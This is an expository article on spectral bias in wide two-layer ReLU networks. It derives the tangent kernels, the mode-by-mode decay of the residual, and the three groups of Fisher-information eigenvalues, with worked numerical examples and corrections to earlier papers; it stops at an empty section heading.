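# Spectral bias in wide two-layer ReLU networks: which functions gradient descent fits first

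## What spectral bias is and why a wide network learns in separate modes

Spectral bias is the tendency of gradient descent to fit some components of a neural network's target function, usually the smooth ones, before others. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on a set of examples. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, the network usually fits the slow wave after a short period of training and the ripple much later, or never if training stops early.

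*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) gave the tendency its name and its best-known demonstration. A network with 6 layers of 256 units was trained to match a sum of ten sine waves at 200 evenly spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1. The waves had random phases and frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, where frequency means the number of full cycles across the interval. Training ran for 80,000 steps with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. Every 100 steps, the researchers computed the Fourier transform of the network's output, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies, and recorded what fraction of each target wave the network had reproduced. They averaged these fractions over ten runs with different phases. The network learned the waves in order from low frequency to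 high. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50, so that most of the error came from the high-frequency waves, but the network still learned the low-frequency waves first.

Learning low frequencies first has a practical benefit. Rahaman and colleagues also took images from two classes of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added a wave-shaped disturbance to the correct labels. A low-frequency disturbance hurt performance on held-out images. A high-frequency one hardly lowered the best performance reached during training, because the network learned the correct labels before the disturbance. Stopping training early enough therefore keeps the network from fitting much of the noise. The same order is a drawback when the high-frequency components are part of the true function. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*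 (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives the example of networks that emulate turbulent flows step by step, where the small scales left unlearned in training grow over time and make long simulations unstable.

Zhi-Qin John Xu, Yaoyu Zhang and Yanyang Xiao independently reported the same order in 2018. Their name for it, the frequency principle, is also used. Zhang wrote in *Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias* (2025) that deep networks "often fit training data from low to high frequencies". *Spectral methods* by Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) similarly describes networks as matching the target from its smoothest component to its most oscillating one. Ainslie and colleagues, however, attribute the order to the kernel, a matrix that governs the training update, and find that the directions in which it makes training slow need not be high frequencies. The kernel explanation goes back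 to an explicit calculation for very wide networks.

### The network, the loss and the meaning of frequency

The calculation is simplest for a network with a single hidden layer, much simpler than the one in the 2019 experiment. A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and outputs

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where the sum runs over m hidden units. Each hidden unit r has its own list of d hidden weights, wᵣ. The unit multiplies the entries of x by these weights and adds up the products, which gives the inner product wᵣ·x. It passes this number on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The cut-off at zero is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The network's output is the sum of what the units pass on, weighted by the output weights aᵣ. The number m is the width. Many networks also add a trainable constant inside each unit, so that the unit computes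 max(0, wᵣ·x + bᵣ). The constant bᵣ is a bias term, and it has nothing to do with the "bias" in spectral bias.

Training starts from random weights. In the standard theoretical setting, every entry of wᵣ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every aᵣ has a mean square of 1, for example by being +1 or −1 at random. The factor 1/√m keeps the output about the same size at any network width.

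There are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The residual at xᵢ is yᵢ − f(xᵢ), the target minus the network's current output. The squared loss is half the average of the squared residuals. Gradient descent computes the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight against its derivative, by an amount proportional to a step size η.

Frequency can also be defined for inputs with more than one dimension. On a circle, functions are built from the waves cos kφ and sin kφ of the angle φ, where the frequency k is the number of cycles per turn. On a sphere, the counterparts of these waves are the spherical harmonics. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial, restricted to the sphere, whose terms all have degree k and whose second derivatives along the coordinate axes add up to zero (Laplace's equation). Harmonics of degree 0 are constants,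 those of degree 1 are linear functions such as x₁, and those of degree 2 include x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². Along any great circle, a harmonic of degree k contains no wave of frequency above k, so the degree limits how fast the function can vary. On a circle, the harmonics of degree k are cos kφ and sin kφ.

### Why a very wide network is nearly linear in its weights

The output f(x) is linear in the output weights aᵣ but not in the hidden weights wᵣ, because each unit switches on or off where wᵣ·x changes sign. The easiest case to analyze is therefore a random-feature network, a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while gradient descent changes only the output weights. This network is exactly linear in its trainable weights at any width.

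If gradient descent also changes the hidden weights, the network is only nearly linear in its weights, and it comes closer to linear as the width m grows. Because of the factor 1/√m, the derivative of the output with respect to one unit's hidden weights wᵣ has size about 1/√m, and training moves wᵣ by a distance of about the same size. Each unit therefore changes the output by about 1/m, and the m units together can change it by an amount of order one, which is enough to fit a target. These small movements switch few units on or off. For an input x of length 1, wᵣ·x typically has size 1 at the start, so a movement of 1/√m can change its sign only if it began very close to zero. With 10,000 units that each move by 0.01, fewer than one unit in a hundred can switch at a given input. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights therefore stay almost constant during training, which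 makes the network nearly linear in its weights.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a general version of this. They replaced the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ stands for all the weights together and ∇f for the list of derivatives of the output with respect to them. The expansion is linear in θ, although it is still a nonlinear function of the input x. If the step size is below a certain threshold, the network stays within a distance of order 1/√width of its linear version throughout training. They also measured the drift, in 2019, on ReLU networks with three hidden layers. They trained networks of various widths on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change of the input and output weights shrank as 1/√width. The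 inner products of the derivatives, which drive training, changed by an amount that shrank faster, close to 1/width.

Training in which these derivatives stay nearly fixed is called the kernel regime. The width needed to stay in this regime depends on the number of examples, among other things. If the hidden weights move far enough to change the derivatives substantially, the network is doing feature learning, and the fixed rates derived next no longer apply.

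### The residual shrinks mode by mode

Let A be the matrix whose entry in row i and column p is the derivative of f(xᵢ) with respect to weight p, divided by √n. Let ρ be the vector of residuals, also divided by √n, so that the loss is half the squared length of ρ. In the kernel regime A stays constant, and one step of gradient descent works out as follows.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −Aᵀρ, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. The step therefore changes the weights by ηAᵀρ.
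2. Any change Δ in the weights changes the outputs, on the same scale as ρ, by AΔ. This step changes them by ηAAᵀρ.
3. The target does not move, so the residual after the step is ρ − ηAAᵀρ. With K = AAᵀ, this is (I − ηK)ρ.
4. K is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It therefore has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1, lists of numbers that K only rescales: Kvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. Write the residual as a combination of them, ρ = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ. The step turns each cᵢ into (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢ.

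A mode is the part of the residual along one eigenvector. Each step multiplies mode i by (1 − ηλᵢ), so after t steps the fraction (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ is left. The modes do not mix. A mode's speed does not depend on its initial size, which agrees with what Rahaman and colleagues saw when they gave the high-frequency waves larger amplitudes. Their network was deep, of moderate width and trained with Adam, so the agreement is only qualitative and does not test the formula.

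At the start, ρ is the target minus the output of the untrained network, which is a random function. Small starting weights make this output negligible. Zhang describes another method, which adds the suitably scaled outputs of two copies of the same network with opposite signs. The sum is zero at the start and has the same kernel as one copy.

When ηλ is small, (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ is close to e^(−2ηλt). The squared error of a mode then falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is the mode's time constant.

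For example, suppose a problem has two modes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the step size is 0.1. Each step multiplies the first mode by 0.9 and the second by 0.999. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the first mode is left (0.9⁵⁰) and about 95% of the second (0.999⁵⁰). The second mode takes about 5,270 steps to shrink to 0.5%. If both modes start at the same size, the loss drops to 49% of its starting value in the first 20 steps, but it is still at 41% after 100 steps and 18% after 500, because the two modes' contributions to the loss decay with time constants of about 5 and 500 steps. A loss curve with a steep start and a long tail is therefore expected when the eigenvalues are spread out, and it does not mean that training has failed.

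A larger step size does not eliminate the difference in learning speed between modes. Training is stable only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1 for every mode, so η must be less than 2 here, where the largest eigenvalue is 1. With η = 1, a single step removes the error in the mode with eigenvalue 1, but about 60% of the error in the slow mode remains after 50 steps.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved the formula for a two-layer ReLU network with output weights fixed at +1 or −1 and hidden weights trained from a small random start. If the network is wide enough and the step size small enough, then with high probability the length of the residual after t steps matches the mode-by-mode prediction up to a small error.

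They wanted to explain why networks fit correct labels faster than random ones. In experiments from the same year, on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, they computed the eigenvectors of the kernel and projected the labels onto them. The correct labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. The researchers also trained on the worst possible labels, equal to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This was extremely slow, as the formula predicts.

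Later work applies the same decomposition outside the theorem's conditions. Ainslie and colleagues trained five models with Adam to solve the Poisson equation on two kinds of data. Instead of assuming a constant kernel, they computed it over the last 100 steps of training. The loss levelled off in eight of the ten cases, and in all eight most of the remaining error lay along directions with small or zero eigenvalues. The initial kernel would not have predicted this error, because the kernel changed during training.

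### From lists of numbers to functions

The entries of K = AAᵀ have a direct meaning. Up to the factor 1/n, the entry for two examples x and y is

k(x, y) = ∇f(x)·∇f(y),

the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at the two inputs. This is the tangent kernel. If a step corrects the output at y, the output at x changes too, since both depend on the same weights, and k(x, y) measures by how much. A positive value means that the two outputs move together.

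An eigenvector of K is a list of n numbers, one per example. As the number of examples grows, these lists become functions and the matrix becomes an averaging operator. The operator takes a function g and returns a new one whose value at x is the average of k(x, y)g(y) over all inputs y, weighted by how often each occurs. An eigenfunction is a function that this operator only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Because the operator depends on the distribution of the inputs, the same network can have different eigenfunctions on different data.

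For the loss used here, the factor per step is still 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the eigenvalue of the operator. Arora and colleagues sum the squared residuals instead of averaging them, so their eigenvalues are n times larger and the allowed step sizes are n times smaller.

### The same eigenvalues from the side of the weights

Statistics arrives at these eigenvalues by another route. Suppose each target value is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of the probability of y is then −½(y − f(x))² plus a constant, so the most probable weights are those with the smallest squared loss. The Fisher information matrix J measures how sharply the data can pin the weights down. By definition it is the average of the outer product of the gradient of the log-probability with itself. (The outer product of a list with itself is the table of all products of two of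 its entries.) Here that gradient is the noise times ∇f(x), and the squared noise averages to 1, so

J = average over inputs x of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

On the n training inputs this is AᵀA, which has a row and a column for every weight, whereas AAᵀ has a row and a column for every example. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2025) studies the random-feature network, where J does not depend on the current output weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such networks, a standard measure of how far apart their predictions are, is ½(u − v)J(u − v)ᵀ, where u and v are their output weights written as rows. A small change of weights along an eigenvector of J with a large eigenvalue therefore makes a large change to the function.

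The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the proof takes a few lines. Let u be an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue λ, not zero, so that AᵀAu = λu. Multiply both sides by A:

AAᵀ(Au) = λ(Au).

So Au is an eigenvector of AAᵀ with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be zero, because its squared length is uᵀAᵀAu, which is λ times the squared length of u. The same argument with Aᵀ in place of A shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of AAᵀ is also an eigenvalue of AᵀA. A maps perpendicular eigenvectors to perpendicular vectors, so each nonzero eigenvalue appears equally often in both matrices. The larger matrix's additional eigenvalues are all zero.

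A case with two examples and three weights illustrates the pairing. Let the rows of A, with the factor 1/√n already included, be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The two outputs then share the middle weight, and each has another weight to itself. AAᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. AᵀA has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. The eigenvalue 3 belongs to the weight direction (1, 2, 1), which raises both outputs equally. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to (1, 0, −1), which raises one output and lowers the other. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to (1, −1, 1), which changes neither output, so gradient descent never moves the weights in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, ten steps leave about 3% of the error that the two outputs have in common and 35% of the difference between their errors. The common error shrinks faster because the outputs share a weight,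 which is a simple example of spectral bias.

AᵀA therefore acts on weights and AAᵀ on functions. Takeuchi and colleagues extend this pairing from a finite sample to the full distribution of Gaussian inputs. In their setting, a weight eigenvector u corresponds to the function that the random-feature network computes when its output weights are u. If u has length 1, the root-mean-square size of this function is √λ. We can therefore use a result about the Fisher matrix to find which functions the network fits and how fast.

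### The two kernels of a two-layer ReLU network

The tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has a closed form as the width goes to infinity. It depends only on the lengths of the two inputs x and y and on the angle θ between them.

If gradient descent changes the output weights, the relevant derivative is that of f(x) with respect to aᵣ, which is max(0, wᵣ·x)/√m. The kernel is the average over the units of max(0, wᵣ·x)max(0, wᵣ·y). With more and more units this tends to the average over a Gaussian random w. Only the part of w in the plane through x and y matters. It points in a uniformly random direction in that plane, and its squared length is 2 on average. The product is nonzero only if this direction lies within 90 degrees of both x and y, which leaves an arc of angle π − θ. If φ is the angle between the direction and x, the average of 2cos φ cos(φ − θ), taken as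 zero outside the arc, gives

output weights trained: k(x, y) = ‖x‖‖y‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The formula stands in this form in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017), which credits it to Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul, who published it in 2009 as the arc-cosine kernel. In *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) the scaling is twice as large. Eigenvalues on that scale are twice as large as well, and one has to correct for this before comparing numbers.

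For the hidden weights the derivative with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the unit is on at x, and zero if it is off. The inner product of two such derivatives is aᵣ²(x·y)/m if the unit is on at both inputs. A random w is on at both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), by the same arc. Since aᵣ² averages to 1, the kernel is

hidden weights trained: k(x, y) = x·y (π − θ) / (2π).

Arora and colleagues use this kernel for inputs of length 1. If gradient descent changes both layers, the list of derivatives is the two layers' lists joined together, so the two kernels add. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) contains the same sum for finite width, on the training examples.

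For inputs of length 1 the values are as follows.

| Angle between x and y | Output weights trained | Hidden weights trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 45° | 0.378 | 0.265 | 0.643 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kernels are largest for inputs that point in the same direction. For small θ, the output-weight kernel is close to ½ − θ²/4, which is flat at the top, while the hidden-weight kernel is close to ½ − θ/(2π), which comes to a point. This difference strongly affects how fast a network can tell two similar inputs apart.

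By symmetry, two training inputs of length 1 at an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) have two modes, the average of the two residuals and their difference. With the output weights trained, the eigenvalues are 0.499 for the average and 0.0012 for the difference, a ratio of about 400. With the hidden weights trained, they are 0.491 and 0.0092, a ratio of about 54. Either way, the network fits the average of the targets at two neighbouring inputs long before it fits their difference, but the delay is several times shorter when the hidden weights are trained.

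### When "low frequency first" is true

The derivation does not involve frequency. Gradient descent fits low frequencies first if the kernel's eigenfunctions are waves or spherical harmonics and the eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises. Both conditions depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs, so they need to be checked for each setting.

They hold, at least approximately, in the setting of *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026). The input is a single number between 0 and 1. The network's output is a constant plus a linear term plus a weighted sum of ReLUs that switch on at points spread evenly over the interval, and training changes only the coefficients. Here the averaging operator undoes a fourth derivative. It takes a function g and returns the function whose fourth derivative is g, subject to conditions at the two ends. An eigenfunction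 u with eigenvalue λ therefore satisfies λu'''' = u. The fourth derivative of a sine wave is the wave itself times the fourth power of its frequency (in radians), so λ is close to one over that fourth power. The number of frequencies that training has resolved therefore grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it takes 16 times as many steps.

Other linear models follow the same algebra but fit the modes in a different order, or in no order. Ainslie and colleagues consider a model that is a sum of fixed sine waves with trainable amplitudes. If the sample points are spaced so that the sampled waves are perpendicular to one another, K has the same eigenvalue for every wave and the model learns all frequencies at the same speed. If the points are spaced differently, the modes are mixtures of waves, and the error in a single wave can rise for a while before it falls. They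 also mention the Jacobi method, a classical procedure for solving the Poisson equation by repeated correction, which also multiplies each mode of the error by a fixed factor per step. Its matrix comes from the equation and has its largest eigenvalues at high frequencies, so the fast oscillations in the error disappear within a few steps while the smooth part shrinks slowly.

A network can also learn intermediate frequencies before low ones. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a toy example in which the input first passes through a layer of random waves whose frequencies cluster around a parameter μ. The network learns low frequencies first when μ = 0, but when μ is nonzero it learns frequencies near μ before the low ones.

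The shape of the data also affects spectral bias. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs along a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals, and defined a target with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the weaker the spectral bias and the easier the high frequencies were to learn. Their explanation is that a function that varies slowly across the plane can still vary quickly along a curve that winds back and forth through it, so a low frequency in the plane can produce a high one along the flower.

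The usual description of spectral bias fits worst when the eigenfunctions are nothing like waves. Ainslie and colleagues trained ordinary dense networks, whose units connect to all grid points, on the Poisson equation. Each eigenvector of the late-training kernel was spread over many sine waves, about as widely as a random direction would be. After training, the error was about the same size at nearly every frequency above the lowest ones. The true solution has smaller components at higher frequencies, so the error relative to the solution grew with frequency. A plot of relative error would show spectral bias, although the fast waves reached their final error level at about the same step as the others.

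## Random hidden weights: the three groups of Fisher eigenvalues

The factor 1 − ηλ determines the order of learning, so predicting that order requires knowing the eigenvalues λ. For a random-feature network with Gaussian inputs, we know them approximately. Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi found the pattern numerically in *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks* (2021; published in *Neural Networks* in 2023). They used 100,000 random inputs to estimate the Fisher matrix of a network with 10,000 hidden units and 10-dimensional inputs. One eigenvalue was far larger than the rest. Next came a group of 10 nearly equal eigenvalues, then a group of 54, then a long tail of very small ones. They then derived the groups from a formula for the entries of the matrix.

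### Why the matrix does not depend on the output weights

The network has no bias terms. Each input x has d independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden unit i has a weight vector wᵢ, whose d entries are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m, where m is the number of hidden units. This is the same network as before, with the factor 1/√m moved into the hidden weights. Gradient descent changes only the output weights v₁, …, vₘ. The output of hidden unit i is Xᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x), and the network's output is f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢXᵢ.

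The entries of the Fisher matrix are averages of products of two derivatives of f(x). Here the derivative with respect to vᵢ is Xᵢ, which contains no output weight, so

Jᵢⱼ = average over inputs x of XᵢXⱼ.

The frozen hidden weights and the input distribution determine J before training starts, so its eigenvalues hold from the first step to the last.

J also determines how much errors in the output weights matter on new inputs. If the weights are off by a vector of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the expected squared error increases by λ. Gradient descent on n examples uses the average of XᵢXⱼ over those examples, which approaches J as n grows. In the 2021 experiments, the groups were visible when n was larger than 10d².

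### From the angle between two units to a power series

Each entry Jᵢⱼ averages a product of two ReLUs over Gaussian inputs, for two fixed weight vectors. The kernel for trained output weights is the same average with the roles exchanged: the two inputs stay fixed and the weight vector is Gaussian. The closed form therefore carries over,

Jᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π),

where θ is now the angle between the two hidden weight vectors. On the diagonal θ is 0 and the entry is ½‖wᵢ‖².

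The eigenvectors are hard to see in this form. Takeishi and colleagues found them by expanding the formula in powers of c = cos θ.

1. The angle satisfies π − θ = π/2 + arcsin c. The bracket becomes πc/2 + g(c), with g(c) = √(1 − c²) + c arcsin c.
2. The derivative of g is simply arcsin c, because the other two terms cancel. Its series is c + c³/6 + 3c⁵/40 + …
3. Since g(0) = 1, integrating term by term gives g(c) = 1 + c²/2 + c⁴/24 + c⁶/80 + …
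4. Dividing by 2π yields

Jᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖ (1/(2π) + c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + c⁶/(160π) + …).

Every coefficient is positive, and all powers above the linear term are even. The terms shrink quickly. The table lists them for two weight vectors of length 1.

| cos θ | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | All higher terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1592 | 0.2500 | 0.0796 | 0.0113 | 0.5000 |
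| 0.5 | 0.1592 | 0.1250 | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.3045 |
| 0.316 | 0.1592 | 0.0791 | 0.0080 | 0.0001 | 0.2462 |
| 0 | 0.1592 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1592 |
| −1 | 0.1592 | −0.2500 | 0.0796 | 0.0113 | 0 |

Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, which is 0.316 for d = 10. At that angle the higher terms make up about 0.03% of the entry. Their share is largest on the diagonal, where it reaches 2.3%.

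### Reading off the eigenvectors

If a matrix has entries uᵢuⱼ, then u is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the squared length of u, and all other eigenvalues are zero. If J is a sum of such matrices and their vectors are nearly perpendicular, its nonzero eigenvalues are close to the squared lengths of those vectors.

The constant term, ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖/(2π), is already such a product, and its vector lists the lengths ‖wᵢ‖. The squared lengths add up to about d, so the eigenvalue is about d/(2π). All the weight vectors have nearly the same length, √(d/m), so moving along the eigenvector raises all output weights by nearly the same amount.

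In the linear term, the lengths of wᵢ and wⱼ cancel those in the cosine, leaving wᵢ·wⱼ/4. Let Wₗᵢ be the l-th weight of unit i. Then wᵢ·wⱼ is the sum of WₗᵢWₗⱼ over l from 1 to d, and each l corresponds to a vector containing the l-th weight of every unit. The squared length of this vector is about 1, because it is a sum of m squares of average size 1/m. With 10,000 units, it typically differs from 1 by 0.014. Any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular because the products of their entries have random signs and mostly cancel. With the factor 1/4, the d vectors therefore give d eigenvalues close to 1/4. A step along the vector for l = 1 raises the output weights of all units with a positive first weight and lowers the others.

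The quadratic term is (wᵢ·wⱼ)²/(4π‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖). Expanding the squared dot product gives products of the form (WₐᵢW_bᵢ)(WₐⱼW_bⱼ), so the vectors have entries WₐᵢW_bᵢ/‖wᵢ‖, with one vector for each of the d(d+1)/2 pairs a ≤ b. The d vectors with a = b add up to the vector with entries ‖wᵢ‖²/‖wᵢ‖ = ‖wᵢ‖, which is already the vector of the constant term. The quadratic term therefore adds only d(d+1)/2 − 1 new directions, and it raises the eigenvalue of the constant term by 1/(4π), from d/(2π) to (2d+1)/(4π).

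We can find the new eigenvalues from the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all eigenvalues. The quadratic term has a trace of about d/(4π). The constant vector accounts for 1/(4π) of this, which leaves (d−1)/(4π) for the new directions. They share it equally, because rotating the input axes mixes them with one another without changing the distribution of the weights. There are d(d+1)/2 − 1 = (d−1)(d+2)/2 new directions, so each has an eigenvalue of about 1/(2π(d+2)).

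| Group | Eigenvalue | How often | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (2d+1)/(4π) | 1 | (2d+1)/(4π) |
| Linear | 1/4 | d | d/4 |
| Quadratic | 1/(2π(d+2)) | d(d+1)/2 − 1 | (d−1)/(4π) |

These values are for hidden weights with variance 1/m. Some papers use variance 1/d, which multiplies every eigenvalue by m/d and leaves their ratios unchanged.

### The remainder can only add

The terms from c⁴ upward form a remainder matrix R. Takeishi and colleagues proved that R is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix of cosines cos θᵢⱼ has this property because its entries are inner products of vectors. By a theorem of Issai Schur, multiplying two such matrices entry by entry preserves the property, so the matrices of fourth, sixth and higher powers of the cosines have it too. Multiplying by the lengths ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖ and the positive coefficients also preserves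 it.

Because R has no negative eigenvalues, none of its eigenvalues can exceed its trace, and R can only raise the eigenvalues of J. If R could have negative eigenvalues, its trace could be small even when some eigenvalues were large, because positive and negative ones could cancel in the sum.

The trace of R is about 0.0113d. For d = 10 that is 0.113, more than eight times a single quadratic eigenvalue, so the trace alone does not rule out a direction in R with a larger eigenvalue than the quadratic group. A symmetry argument rules this out for infinitely many units. Takeuchi and colleagues proved in 2025 that R maps the functions of all three groups to multiples of themselves, so it adds the same small amount to every eigenvalue in a group and does not mix the groups. R contains only even powers, so it adds nothing to the linear group, whose eigenvalue is exactly 1/4.

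The other two corrections are small. *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information* (Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2025) calculates the function that the network computes along each of these eigenvectors when there are infinitely many units. The mean square of that function is the eigenvalue with the remainder included. For d = 10, it is 1.673 for the constant group, compared with 1.671 in the table, and 0.0138 for the quadratic group, compared with 0.0133. The remainder consists of further groups of eigenvalues. For d = 10, the largest are 660 equal eigenvalues of about 0.00008, some 170 times smaller than the quadratic ones.

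### What the kink contributes

If the hidden units passed on wᵢ·x unchanged, Jᵢⱼ would be wᵢ·wⱼ. J would then have d eigenvalues near 1, and the other m − d would be zero. Such a network can only represent linear functions of x, however many units it has. The constant and quadratic groups exist because the ReLU has a kink at zero.

We can separate the two contributions exactly by writing max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. When we average XᵢXⱼ over the Gaussian inputs, the products of a linear part and an absolute value cancel, because x and −x are equally likely and replacing x by −x flips the sign of these products. The linear parts contribute ¼ wᵢ·wⱼ, which produces the entire linear group, and the absolute values produce everything else.

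The constant group's eigenvalue is so large because a ReLU's output is never negative. The average output of unit i is ‖wᵢ‖/√(2π), and the product of two such averages is the constant term of the series, ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖/(2π). Raising all output weights together raises the network's output at practically every input, so a small change in this direction has a large effect. Takeishi and colleagues connect this with the Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which a matrix without negative entries has a top eigenvector without negative entries.

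Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. Like the ReLU, it is z/2 plus an even function, so its linear group must also have the eigenvalue 1/4. Takeishi and Takeuchi (2024), in *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models*, cite their 2022 result with Iida that a similar grouping holds for softplus.

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) introduced the kink gradually. Their units leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gives a linear unit and ε = 1 a ReLU. Both layers count as trainable, unlike in the random-feature network. The network had 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which makes 460 weights. At ε = 0, only 60 eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix were above zero. As ε grew, almost all the others rose in proportion to ε². The exceptions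 were 20 that stayed at zero because doubling a unit's hidden weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output. At ε = 1 there were 63 large eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the extra three, one per network output, to the ReLU's positive average output, which also causes the constant group.

Applying the same split to a random-feature network with these units gives eigenvalues of (1 − ε/2)² for the linear group and ε² times the ReLU values for the other two. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the linear eigenvalues are about 0.90 and the constant one is 0.017, whereas for a ReLU the constant eigenvalue is the largest.

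An earlier calculation shows how much the large eigenvalue depends on the average output. *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network* (Pennington and Worah, 2018) derives the whole spectrum for networks in which both layers are trainable and the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs are equal and large. The theory covers only units whose average output is zero. Half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero if these units are linear, and all are positive if they are nonlinear. For a ReLU shifted to have zero average output and scaled to a mean square of 1, the eigenvalues run from 0.27 to 6.4, and no single one stands far above the rest. The spectrum also lacks the groups in the table, as expected, because those groups need many more hidden units than inputs.

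### The three groups hold 97.7% of the trace

The trace of J is the sum of ½‖wᵢ‖² over all units, about d/2. The sums over the three groups add up to

(2d+1)/(4π) + d/4 + (d−1)/(4π) = d/4 + 3d/(4π).

Together, the three groups account for 1/2 + 3/(2π), or 97.7%, of the trace d/2, whatever the value of d. The diagonal of J, where c = 1, gives the same share more quickly, since the first three terms of the series contribute 0.4887 of the total of 0.5. The linear group always accounts for half of the trace. For d = 10, the constant group accounts for 33% and the quadratic group for 14%, and as d grows these shares approach 31.8% and 15.9%.

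If the output weights are +1 or −1 at random, the mean square of the network's output is the trace of J. So 97.7% of the mean square of a random network's output comes from d(d+3)/2 directions (65 for d = 10), whether the network has a thousand hidden units or a million. This percentage applies to random networks, but a target can lie entirely in the remaining directions, and the network will then learn it extremely slowly.

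Takeishi and Takeuchi used the concentration to bound the error in estimating the output weights from n noisy examples. Their estimator searches a grid along the directions of the three groups and sets the weights to zero along all others. If the vector of true output weights has length at most 1, the leading term of the bound is of order d² log n / n and does not depend on the number of hidden units. Another term, about 0.0225d divided by the noise variance, comes from the neglected 2.3% and does not shrink with more data. For d = 10 and noise of variance 1, the bound therefore never falls below about 0.23. Lowering that limit would require including the next group of eigenvectors.

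### A correction to the quadratic eigenvalue

The 2021 paper gives 1/(2πd) for the quadratic group instead of 1/(2π(d+2)). This cannot be right for d from 2 to 13, because the three groups would then add up to more than the trace. With d = 10, for example, they would add up to 1.671 + 2.5 + 54 × 0.0159 = 5.03, while the trace is 5.

The error lies in the length of the vectors. Takeishi and colleagues scaled the quadratic vectors by √d, which brings their length close to 1 when d is large, but they could only bound the deviation. Takeishi and Takeuchi calculated it exactly three years later. For two different coordinates a and b, the mean squared length of the vector is d times the mean of Zₐ²Z_b²/‖Z‖², where Z is a standard Gaussian vector. The length and direction of Z are independent, so this mean is a product of two known means, and the mean squared length is d/(d+2). For d = 10 that is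 0.83 instead of 1. Multiplying 1/(2πd) by d/(d+2) gives the corrected eigenvalue, which brings the sum for d = 10 to 4.89, below the trace.

A smaller error affects the size of the remainder, which Takeuchi and colleagues state is below 2.6% of the trace when d is large. Their calculation uses 3d² + 2d for a sum that should be 3d² + 6d. With the correct sum, the remainder is 2.3% of the trace for every d, as Ho and colleagues also state.

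### Numerical checks and the width that the theorem needs

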